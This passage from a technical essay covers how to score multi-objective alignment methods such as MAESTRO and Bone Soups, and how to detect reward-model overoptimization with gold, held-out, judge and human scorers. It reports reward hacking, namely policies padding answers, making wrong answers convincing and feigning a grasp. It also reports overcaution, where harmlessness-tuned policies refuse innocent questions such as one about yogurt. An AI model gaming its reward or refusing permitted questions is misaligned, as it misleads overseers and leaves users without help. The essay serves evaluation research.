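A larger spread isn't necessarily more useful. If Y replaced its model at (5, 1) with one at (5.01, −10), its spread would rise from 4 to 11. The new model isn't dominated, but it scores 11 points lower on harmlessness and only 0.01 higher on helpfulness. Spread also doesn't measure how well a set covers the middle of the front. The two HH-RLHF specialists that Tan and colleagues trained have a spread of 2.31 but offer no intermediate trade-off.

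Tan and colleagues also report *preference compliance*, the average cosine of the angle between the weights and the rewards:

$$\mathrm{PC} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{W}|}\sum_{w \in \mathcal{W}} \frac{\sum_i w_i J_i(\pi_w)}{\lVert w \rVert\, \lVert J(\pi_w) \rVert}$$

The idea is that a user who asks for 90% helpfulness and 10% harmlessness should get rewards in those proportions. But the cosine depends only on the direction of the reward vector, not its size. A model that scores (0.09, 0.01) at those weights gets a perfect 1, while one that scores (5, 1) gets 0.996. A method can therefore have uniformly low rewards and still get the highest possible compliance.

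A method can also score well on compliance without responding to the weights. Tan and colleagues test six settings, with weights of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9 on the first objective. X gives everyone (3, 3), yet its compliance over those settings is 0.90. Tan and colleagues describe PLC's compliance as staying above 0.9, but this is weak evidence of control by itself, and the spread is better evidence.

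Adding a constant to the rewards changes compliance too. Here are the cosines at equal weights for the average HH-RLHF rewards that Tan and colleagues published, before and after adding 2 to both reward scales:

| Method | Original rewards | Both rewards plus 2 |
|---|---|---|
| PLC | 0.77 | 0.96 |
| Rewards-in-Context | 0.66 | 0.96 |
| GAPO | 0.56 | 0.93 |
| Rewarded Soups | −0.79 | 0.98 |

Rewarded Soups moves from last place to first, even though its helpfulness rewards are the worst of the four. The shift makes its two scores nearly equal, which is enough for a high cosine at equal weights. Only differences between reward scores are meaningful, so both columns are equally valid. An evaluator who wants to test control could instead check how often raising an objective's weight raises its reward. Adding a constant to the rewards or changing their units does not affect that check.

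### When the scores disagree

Lee and colleagues report four of these scores over five training seeds. On BeaverTails, with harmlessness and helpfulness as the objectives, the means and standard deviations are:

| Method | Hypervolume | Inner product | Worst-served | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAESTRO | **10.590 ± 0.221** | **1.320 ± 0.040** | **0.760 ± 0.029** | **1.161 ± 0.016** |
| Bone Soups | 9.475 ± 0.107 | 1.124 ± 0.021 | 0.407 ± 0.018 | 2.003 ± 0.048 |
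| Rewarded Soups | 8.790 ± 0.083 | 0.976 ± 0.018 | 0.293 ± 0.019 | 2.032 ± 0.041 |
| Panacea | 7.717 ± 0.320 | 0.766 ± 0.055 | 0.315 ± 0.071 | 1.245 ± 0.066 |
| Rewards-in-Context | 6.603 ± 0.220 | 0.828 ± 0.044 | 0.024 ± 0.078 | 2.162 ± 0.148 |

MAESTRO leads on all four scores. Its margins on the first three are much larger than the variation between seeds, but its lead over Panacea on the gap, 0.084, is only a little larger than Panacea's standard deviation. MAESTRO also leads on all four scores for humour and helpfulness, with a hypervolume of 8.867 compared with 6.976 for Bone Soups, the next best. The choice of score therefore hardly affects the main conclusion for these tasks. However, Panacea has the second-best gap in the table but the lowest inner product, which shows the weakness of the gap as a score.

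On the summarization task, each score has a different leader:

| Method | Hypervolume | Inner product | Worst-served | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAESTRO | **1.478 ± 0.111** | 0.604 ± 0.041 | −0.282 ± 0.028 | 2.153 ± 0.214 |
| Bone Soups | 1.470 ± 0.026 | 0.645 ± 0.024 | **−0.184 ± 0.004** | 2.256 ± 0.042 |
| Rewards-in-Context | 1.321 ± 0.035 | 0.331 ± 0.024 | −0.244 ± 0.012 | **1.324 ± 0.057** |
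| Rewarded Soups | 0.923 ± 0.024 | 0.329 ± 0.014 | −0.274 ± 0.006 | 1.958 ± 0.039 |
| Panacea | 0.790 ± 0.019 | **0.670 ± 0.015** | −0.618 ± 0.041 | 3.139 ± 0.035 |

MAESTRO leads in hypervolume by 0.008, but with five seeds per method, the standard error of that difference is about 0.05, so the lead is indistinguishable from zero. MAESTRO is third on the inner product and fourth on the worst-served preference, where Bone Soups leads it by 0.098, almost eight times the standard error of that difference. Bone Soups has the stronger overall case here, although ranking by hypervolume alone would put MAESTRO first. Bone Soups ties for first on hypervolume, comes second on the inner product and is first on the worst-served preference.

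Panacea's results are the strangest, with the highest inner product but the lowest hypervolume. Its score is −0.62 at its worst-served preference, and adding its gap gives about 2.52 at its best. It therefore serves some users very well and others badly, which the average doesn't show. The two objectives barely conflict on this task, so there is little trade-off to measure, and the ranking can depend on small differences in how a score treats extremes.

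Hypervolume and inner product can also disagree on tasks where the objectives clearly conflict. *UniARM* (Xie, Ban and colleagues, 2026) compares methods on helpfulness and harmlessness. GenARM trains a separate reward model for each objective and uses these to steer a frozen model during generation, while MOD blends the predictions of specialist models. GenARM has the higher hypervolume, 97.68 to 88.73, but MOD has the higher inner product, 2.36 to 1.78. One plausible explanation is that GenARM reaches good trade-offs but often doesn't produce them at the matching preference weights. The paper's own method leads on both scores, with 129.16 and 3.58, so the disagreement affects only the order of the other methods.

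### What no list of scores can establish

Reporting several scores doesn't fully solve the problem. Set A is *better* than set B if, for every model in B, A contains a model that is at least as good on every objective, while the reverse isn't true. Ideally, a score would be higher for A than for B exactly when A is better.

No such score exists, as we can see from three sets of one model each: (3, 3), (5, 1) and (4, 4). Neither (3, 3) nor (5, 1) is better than the other, so their scores must be equal. The same is true of (4, 4) and (5, 1), so all three must have the same score. But (4, 4) is better than (3, 3), so its score should be higher.

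Zitzler and colleagues proved a much stronger result in 2003. With two or more objectives, no finite list of numbers, each computed from one set at a time, is always enough to determine whether one set is better than another, whatever rule the evaluator uses to compare the lists. The theorem allows sets of any size, including infinite ones. If the number of models is fixed, a long enough list is sufficient. For eleven models and two objectives, the 22 scores are enough, but reporting them means publishing the front itself.

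So even though MAESTRO scores best on every metric on BeaverTails, those scores don't prove that its front lies outside the others. The evidence for that is in the plotted fronts.

Hypervolume still supports a one-way conclusion. If A has the larger hypervolume, B can't be better than A. Changing the reference point could reverse the ranking of X and Y because neither is better than the other. Spread and compliance don't support even this one-way conclusion. A single model at (6, 6) is better than Y's two models together, yet its spread is zero.

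Comparing two sets directly avoids the theorem. Zitzler and colleagues proposed measuring how much an evaluator would have to add to every score in A before A matched or beat every model in B:

$$\varepsilon(A, B) = \max_{b \in B}\; \min_{a \in A}\; \max_i\, (b_i - a_i)$$

If $\varepsilon(A, B)$ is zero or negative and $\varepsilon(B, A)$ is positive, A is better. For X and Y, $\varepsilon$ is 2 in both directions, so neither is better. The units of the rewards affect the size of $\varepsilon$ but not its sign.

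Direct comparison often ends without a winner. Mukherjee and colleagues compared HaM with Rewards-in-Context and a weighted-sum baseline on harmlessness and helpfulness. HaM dominated both on a small model, but only the weighted sum on a larger one. After further training of the small model, no method dominated another. Mukherjee and colleagues call HaM the best because it dominated most often, but that count doesn't help someone choosing a method for the further-trained model. Their plotted points are also averages over separate clusters of prompts, so part of a front's width may reflect differences between prompts rather than policies.

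### Scoring by what users want

Dominance demands agreement from every possible user. A developer usually has particular users in mind and can accept a method that serves them well, even if someone with unusual preferences would choose another. Researchers in multi-objective reinforcement learning call this the *utility-based* approach, and Hayes and colleagues set it out in their 2022 guide to the field. The evaluator writes down how users value combinations of rewards, as utility functions $u$, and how common each function is. A set's score is the average utility that users get when each chooses the best model for them:

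$$\mathrm{EU}(A) = \mathbb{E}_{u}\Big[\max_{a \in A} u(a)\Big]$$

If every user has a weighted-sum utility, with weights spread evenly over the grid, Y scores 4.09 and X scores 3, as before. Now suppose some users need both qualities and value a model at the lower of its two scores. They get 3 from X but only 1 from either of Y's models. If more than about 35% of users are like this, and each user gets a single model, X becomes the better choice. Zitzler's theorem still holds, since neither set is better for everyone. The evaluator has answered the narrower question of which set is better for a particular mix of users, which is usually the right question for a deployment decision.

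Expected utility lets each user have the best model in the set, while the inner product uses the model that the method supplies for the stated weights. With weighted-sum utilities on the same grid, the difference between the two scores is the loss from poor steering. Kong and colleagues measured such a loss for merged specialists and found that setting the merging proportions equal to the user's weights, as Rewarded Soups does, lost up to 24.7% of the attainable utility on a summarization task. Their own method selects from its evolved set instead. An evaluator who does this should again select on validation prompts.

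Kong and colleagues report two utilities, the weighted sum and the weighted Tchebycheff distance from an ideal point. The Tchebycheff distance also gives credit to balanced models where the front curves inward. On safety prompts, their method was the best on both utilities, which is stronger evidence than a lead on either alone.

The obvious objection is that developers seldom know what users want. Averaging over an even grid doesn't avoid this problem, because it assumes that users who want only harmlessness are as common as users who want an equal balance. Panacea ranks first on the summarization results under that assumption. If most users had the preference that Panacea serves worst, it would rank last, because every other method averages at least −0.28 there.

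Hypervolume doesn't avoid the assumption either. Mukherjee and colleagues cite a formula that expresses it as an average over random directions $w$ with positive components:

$$\mathrm{HV}(A) \;\propto\; \mathbb{E}_w\Big[\max_{a \in A}\, \min_i \Big(\frac{a_i - q_i}{w_i}\Big)^{M}\Big]$$

Each direction corresponds to a user who wants gains over $q$ in fixed proportions and values a model by the objective that falls furthest short of those proportions. Hypervolume is therefore an expected utility over a population of users that is assumed rather than surveyed, and that changes whenever the evaluator moves $q$. Its advantage is that it respects dominance. Expected utility almost does too, because if every user values higher rewards, a better set never scores lower, though it may tie.

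### Which score for which question

An evaluator who publishes the average rewards of every model, with the weights that produced it, lets readers compute any of these scores for themselves. The choice of headline score then depends on the question:

| Question | Suitable score | Precaution |
|---|---|---|
| Is one front at least as good everywhere? | direct comparison, $\varepsilon$ in both directions | expect many cases with no winner |
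| How much of the range of trade-offs does a method cover? | hypervolume | fix $q$ in advance, try a second $q$, and use equal numbers of models |
| Do users get high reward at the weights they state? | inner product | put the rewards on a justified common scale |
| Does the method fail some users? | worst-served preference | measure gains over the starting model |
| Can the weights change the model's behaviour much? | maximum spread | check what the extreme models give up |
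| Which method should a developer deploy for known users? | expected utility | repeat it with other plausible user populations |

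## Checking the rewards that stand in for the objectives

The bounds so far (specialists' scores, pooled fronts and calculated ceilings) all use proxy rewards from reward models, so relying on them means assuming that a higher score indicates a more helpful or more harmless model. That assumption can fail through *overoptimization*, in which training keeps raising a proxy reward after the quality it stands for has started to fall. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

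### How a higher reward can mean a worse model

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three possible responses. Two are ordinary answers with true quality 0.9 and 0.6, each starting at a probability of 0.49. The third starts at 0.02 and has a true quality of only 0.4, but a superficial feature raises its reward. The reward is 0.6 times true quality plus 0.4 times a score for that feature. Suppose the feature score is 1 for the third response and 0 for the others. The rewards are then 0.54, 0.36 and 0.64, and exponential tilting gives the exact optimum for each KL coefficient $\beta$:

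| $\beta$ | KL (nats) | Average reward | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| starting model | 0 | 0.454 | 0.743 |
| 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.495 | 0.794 |
| 0.1 | 0.32 | 0.525 | 0.818 |
| 0.05 | 0.81 | 0.559 | 0.780 |
| 0.02 | 3.05 | 0.626 | 0.471 |

As the penalty weakens, probability at first moves mainly from the second response to the first, so reward and quality rise together. Under a still weaker penalty, the third response dominates, and the policy with the highest reward is much worse than the starting model. Each policy is the exact optimum for its penalty, so the optimization is not at fault. Checking the reward model on the starting model's responses would give little warning, because 98% of them are the two responses that the reward model ranks correctly.

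Some errors in a reward do no harm. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a constant added to every reward. Depending on the error, true quality can also rise throughout optimization, fall from the start, or fall and then recover. Experiments have repeatedly found harm from aggressive optimization, but the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) goes too far in calling such harm inevitable at high KL.

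### The gold-reward experiment

Tracking true quality throughout training would take a huge number of human judgments. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the people with a *gold* reward model of 6 billion parameters, whose scores defined true quality. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses. They trained proxy models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on most of these labels, optimized policies against the proxies, and recorded both the proxy and gold scores. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) explains that the gold model is larger than the proxies because human preferences are too complex for a network of limited size to capture.

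Gold scores rose and then fell while proxy scores kept climbing. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence, these formulas fitted the gain in gold score:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(a - b \log d)$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ differ between the two methods and depend on the proxy. For best-of-n, the gain peaks at $d = a/2b$ and falls to zero at twice that distance, or four times the KL. For reinforcement learning, it falls to zero at $e$ times the peak distance, or about 7.4 times the KL. If the gain from a training run peaks at 10 nats, the formula predicts that it will be zero at 74. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using results up to $n$ = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to $n$ = 60,000.

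Larger proxies and more preference data reduced the damage. The KL penalty helped only as early stopping would, by limiting the drift. It did not improve the gold score at a given KL, although Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" reports that reinforcement learning moved the model much further from its starting point, measured by KL divergence, than best-of-n sampling did for similar gains. Two methods at equal KL may therefore have exploited the reward model to very different degrees. Matching KL makes a comparison of proxy rewards fairer, but one score may still be less trustworthy than the other.

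### Combined rewards and newer evidence

Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) extended this work to two rewards in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*. They trained GPT-2, a small early language model, to continue everyday conversations. One reward measured how many words the model's reply shared with a reference reply, and the other measured whether both replies had the same intent, such as asking or informing. Training on either reward alone, with no KL penalty, first raised and then lowered a separate evaluation score.

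The reward level at which the evaluation score peaks is called the *proxy point*. When the two rewards were combined, the best pair of levels differed from their separate proxy points, and training towards that pair gave better results. An evaluator therefore can't assume that a safe helpfulness score found in a helpfulness-only run still applies once harmlessness is in the reward. However, the evaluation score was an average of other automatic text metrics, so this experiment doesn't show what people would have preferred.

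More recent studies find the same pattern with other kinds of reward. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) uses rubrics, which are checklists for scoring responses. On medical questions unlike the training data, the gold score peaked at 31.2% and later averaged 28.2%, while the proxy rose to 72%. Part of that small fall may come from taking the highest of many noisy measurements as the peak, but the fall on science questions, from 67.5% to 50.4%, is too large to explain that way.

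Overoptimization can also begin very early. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a legal reasoning model's proxy reward rose from −0.350 to −0.088 between training steps 15 and 45, while its accuracy on 84 test questions fell from 50% to 33%, a drop of about 2.2 standard errors. The logged KL stayed below 0.01, but training software often logs KL per token, which understates the drift of a whole response. By the end of training, accuracy on 320 questions had fallen by 43 percentage points, and the answers were 86 words longer, with more citations and legal jargon.

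The amount of preference data also limits how much drift is useful. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, analyse a simplified model in which true rewards are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$. Developers learn about them only from $M$ comparisons, and a fraction $p$ of all responses is relevant to any given prompt. With a KL budget of $K$, the gain in true reward is at most

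$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\; \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

The $K$ term gives the earlier square-root ceiling, and the data term is new. If $p$ is 0.001 and developers have 300,000 comparisons, the data term is 6.4 nats, and drifting further can't raise the limit. With 30,000 comparisons, the data term is 4.1 nats. These figures are illustrative, because real reward models generalize from one response to similar ones. But the predicted growth with data closely matched experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, with an $R^2$ of 0.97 to 0.99.

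### Why single-objective baselines are the most exposed

Only the KL penalty restrains a specialist from exploiting its reward model. In a multi-objective run, a response that exploits one reward model may score badly on another. Suppose a second reward in the three-response example gives 0.5 to each ordinary answer and 0 to the third response. At $\beta = 0.02$, the exact optima are:

| Policy | First reward | True quality on the first objective |
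|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.454 | 0.743 |
| Specialist on the first reward | 0.626 | 0.471 |
| Equal weights on both rewards | 0.538 | 0.897 |

The equal-weight policy keeps only 49% of the specialist's reward gain, but its true quality has risen, while the specialist's has fallen well below the starting model's. The earlier argument that a low share of the gain is reliable evidence of a loss therefore applies only to the proxy reward.

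The second reward helps only if it penalizes the flaw in the first. If both reward models overrate long answers, combining them doesn't remove the problem. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) found that a weak second scorer can also do harm. In *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, they averaged an ordinary reward model's score with one from a model that grades attributes such as correctness and verbosity. On prompts unlike the reward models' training data, the gold score rose steadily when they trained a policy on this average. But best-of-n sampling with the average did worse than with the ordinary reward model alone.

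An evaluator can make the specialist a better reference by scoring its saved checkpoints with a reward model that wasn't used in training, then plotting that score against the training reward. If the score starts to fall as the training reward rises, the checkpoint where the score peaked is probably a better guide to achievable quality than the final one. The final checkpoint is still useful as a reference for the training reward.

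Calculated ceilings on reward need a similar correction. Mroueh shows that when a policy is optimized for a proxy reward, its gain in true reward is at most its gain in proxy reward minus a term for how much the proxy overrates responses.

### Held-out reward models

Re-scoring existing responses with *held-out* reward models, meaning ones that no method used in training, is the check that takes the least compute, because it needs no new training or text generation. With eleven weight settings and 2,000 prompts, each method has 22,000 responses to score per objective.

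Lee and colleagues checked harmlessness and helpfulness with one held-out reward model per objective. MAESTRO still had the outermost front on both BeaverTails and HH-RLHF, while the front of Rewards-in-Context fell well inside those of the methods trained by reinforcement learning. They attribute this to Rewards-in-Context's heavy dependence on the particular reward models whose scores it was trained on. MAESTRO's lead is therefore unlikely to come only from exploiting its training rewards, although one held-out model per objective is a limited test.

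Re-scoring also exposed a flaw in the training reward for harmlessness. When harmlessness had most of the weight on HH-RLHF, the policies refused innocent questions such as "What are some of the health benefits of yogurt?" The training reward model gave these refusals high scores, but the held-out one penalized them. As a result, in the harmlessness-heavy half of every method's front, putting more weight on harmlessness made the policies less helpful and also less harmless, as scored by the held-out model. A harmlessness specialist is at the far end of that half, so its high training score is a poor guide to the best achievable harmlessness.

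Lee and colleagues treat BeaverTails as the cleaner comparison because its prompts are harmful and refusal is the correct response. That is reasonable for ranking methods, but a dataset on which refusal is usually correct can't show whether a model refuses too often. Refusal also isn't clearly right on every BeaverTails prompt. The refused hunting question from the introduction comes from that dataset, and hunting with a licence is legal in many places.

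### Language-model judges

An evaluator can give a language-model judge written instructions to penalize needless refusals. Grading 500 responses at each of eleven settings on two objectives takes 11,000 judgments per method, which costs more than running a small reward model but far less than hiring people. A judge can rank models differently from the training reward, as one did when Tan and colleagues compared PLC with the harmlessness specialist.

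Judges have their own biases. They may favour longer answers, the answer shown first, or text that resembles their own writing. Presenting each pair in both orders exposes the order bias, and comparing answers of similar length reduces the length bias. Length is especially important because it can account for much of the apparent improvement from RLHF, according to research summarized in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025).

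Shared training data is harder to detect. HH-RLHF has been public since 2022, so a judge may have been trained on the same comparisons as the reward model. Some developers use language models to label the data for multi-attribute reward models. If the judge belongs to the same family as the labeling model, it may agree with the reward model only because a similar model wrote the labels. Evaluators often can't check for this overlap because few developers publish a judge's full training data.

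### Human ratings

Human ratings come closest to measuring the intended objectives, but they cost the most. If raters prefer method A in 55% of comparisons, that result is two standard errors from an even split only after about 400 comparisons. Eleven settings and two objectives would require 8,800 comparisons for a single pair of methods. Testing only the two end settings and the middle one reduces this to 2,400. Raters should judge each objective separately, as they did for Bai and colleagues, because a single overall preference can't show which quality changed.

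People also make systematic errors. *Rethinking the Role of Proxy Rewards in Language Model Alignment* (2024) cites evidence that complexity and an assertive tone sway human preferences. Training can exploit these errors. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* cites a finding that RLHF can make incorrect answers more convincing, and Gao and colleagues mention an earlier experiment in which a robotic hand trained on human feedback learned only to appear to grasp a ball.

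The gold-model experiment doesn't capture the problem of raters missing errors, because the gold model's labels are correct by definition. When raters may miss errors, the evaluator needs experts or questions with known answers. The legal model's longer answers with more citations might have impressed a non-lawyer, but a test with known answers showed that its accuracy had fallen.

### Reading samples at the ends of the front

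The ends of the front are the best place to start reading responses because one reward has all the weight there, so its flaws show most clearly. Reading 50 responses from each end takes an hour or two, and bare refusals and padded answers are easy to recognize.

If a flaw affects 5% of responses, a random sample of 50 has a 92% chance of including at least one example. For a flaw that affects 1%, the chance is only 39%. Reading the highest-scoring responses as well makes finding a flaw more likely, because overoptimization favours responses that the reward model overrates. Readers shouldn't know which method wrote each response. Even then, they can't rank methods of similar quality by impression, but they may notice a problem that can be measured, such as the refusal rate on a set of harmless questions. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, recommends adversarial prompts and safety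 tests as well as human judgments, since ordinary prompts may not trigger a flaw.

### When scorers disagree, and when they agree

Suppose method A scores higher on the training rewards, but method B scores higher on a held-out reward model and with human raters. The evaluator can conclude that A is better at raising the training rewards, but has no good reason to call it more helpful or harmless.

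Disagreement between two held-out scorers is less conclusive, because either could be wrong. The evaluator should read the responses on which the scorers differ most, since these often reveal the reason. In the yogurt case, anyone who reads the question and the refusal can see that the held-out model is clearly right. If reading doesn't settle the disagreement, the evaluator should leave the methods unranked on that part of the front rather than average the conflicting scores, which would hide the problem.

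Agreement between the training reward and a held-out scorer can also mislead if their errors are correlated. In a setting described by Gao and colleagues, the training reward is true quality plus an independent error, and both are normally distributed with equal variance. Choosing responses with a reward 2 points above average then raises true quality by only 1 point on average, and the other point is error. A held-out scorer with equally large but independent errors would show the correct average gain of 1. If its errors had a correlation of 0.8 with the training reward's errors, it would show a gain of 1.8, and almost all of the 2-point improvement would appear real.

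Adding scorers with strongly correlated errors helps very little. If five scorers' errors have pairwise correlations of 0.8, their average is about as accurate as 1.2 independent scorers. A held-out model is therefore most useful when its base model, preference data and labellers all differ from those of the reward models used in training. Evaluators should report all three, because "held-out" means only that the methods didn't train on that model.

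### Objectives left out of the set

All of these checks can succeed while the model gets worse at something nobody chose to measure. Suppose an evaluation covers helpfulness and harmlessness but not factual accuracy:

| Model | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Factual accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1.2 | 0.8 | 60% |
| Q | 1.0 | 0.7 | 85% |

P dominates Q on the two measured objectives, so Q is excluded from the front. If accuracy is included, neither dominates the other, and many users would choose Q. Better specialists or a tighter ceiling wouldn't reveal the loss, because they use the same two objectives. Perfect reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness wouldn't reveal it either, unless one of those objectives included accuracy.

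Optimization can make such losses likely when qualities compete for a limited resource. Lee and colleagues, for example, limit responses to 128 tokens in their experiments. If the rewards favour detail and safety advice but not statements of uncertainty, training can push the policy to use all the tokens for the first two. Gao and colleagues cite a 2020 result by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell that, under certain conditions, optimizing a proxy that omits relevant features can cause an unlimited loss of true value, whatever the optimization method.

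Evaluators should measure several qualities that no method trained on and compare each model's results with the starting model's. For a general assistant, these qualities might include factual accuracy, refusals of harmless questions and response length. Developers should keep these measures out of the training reward, or they will become proxies that training can exploit. The list will never be complete, so it also makes sense to ask some human raters which response they would rather have received overall. If they often prefer a model that the front shows as dominated, the evaluation may be missing an objective, and the raters' reasons can help identify it.
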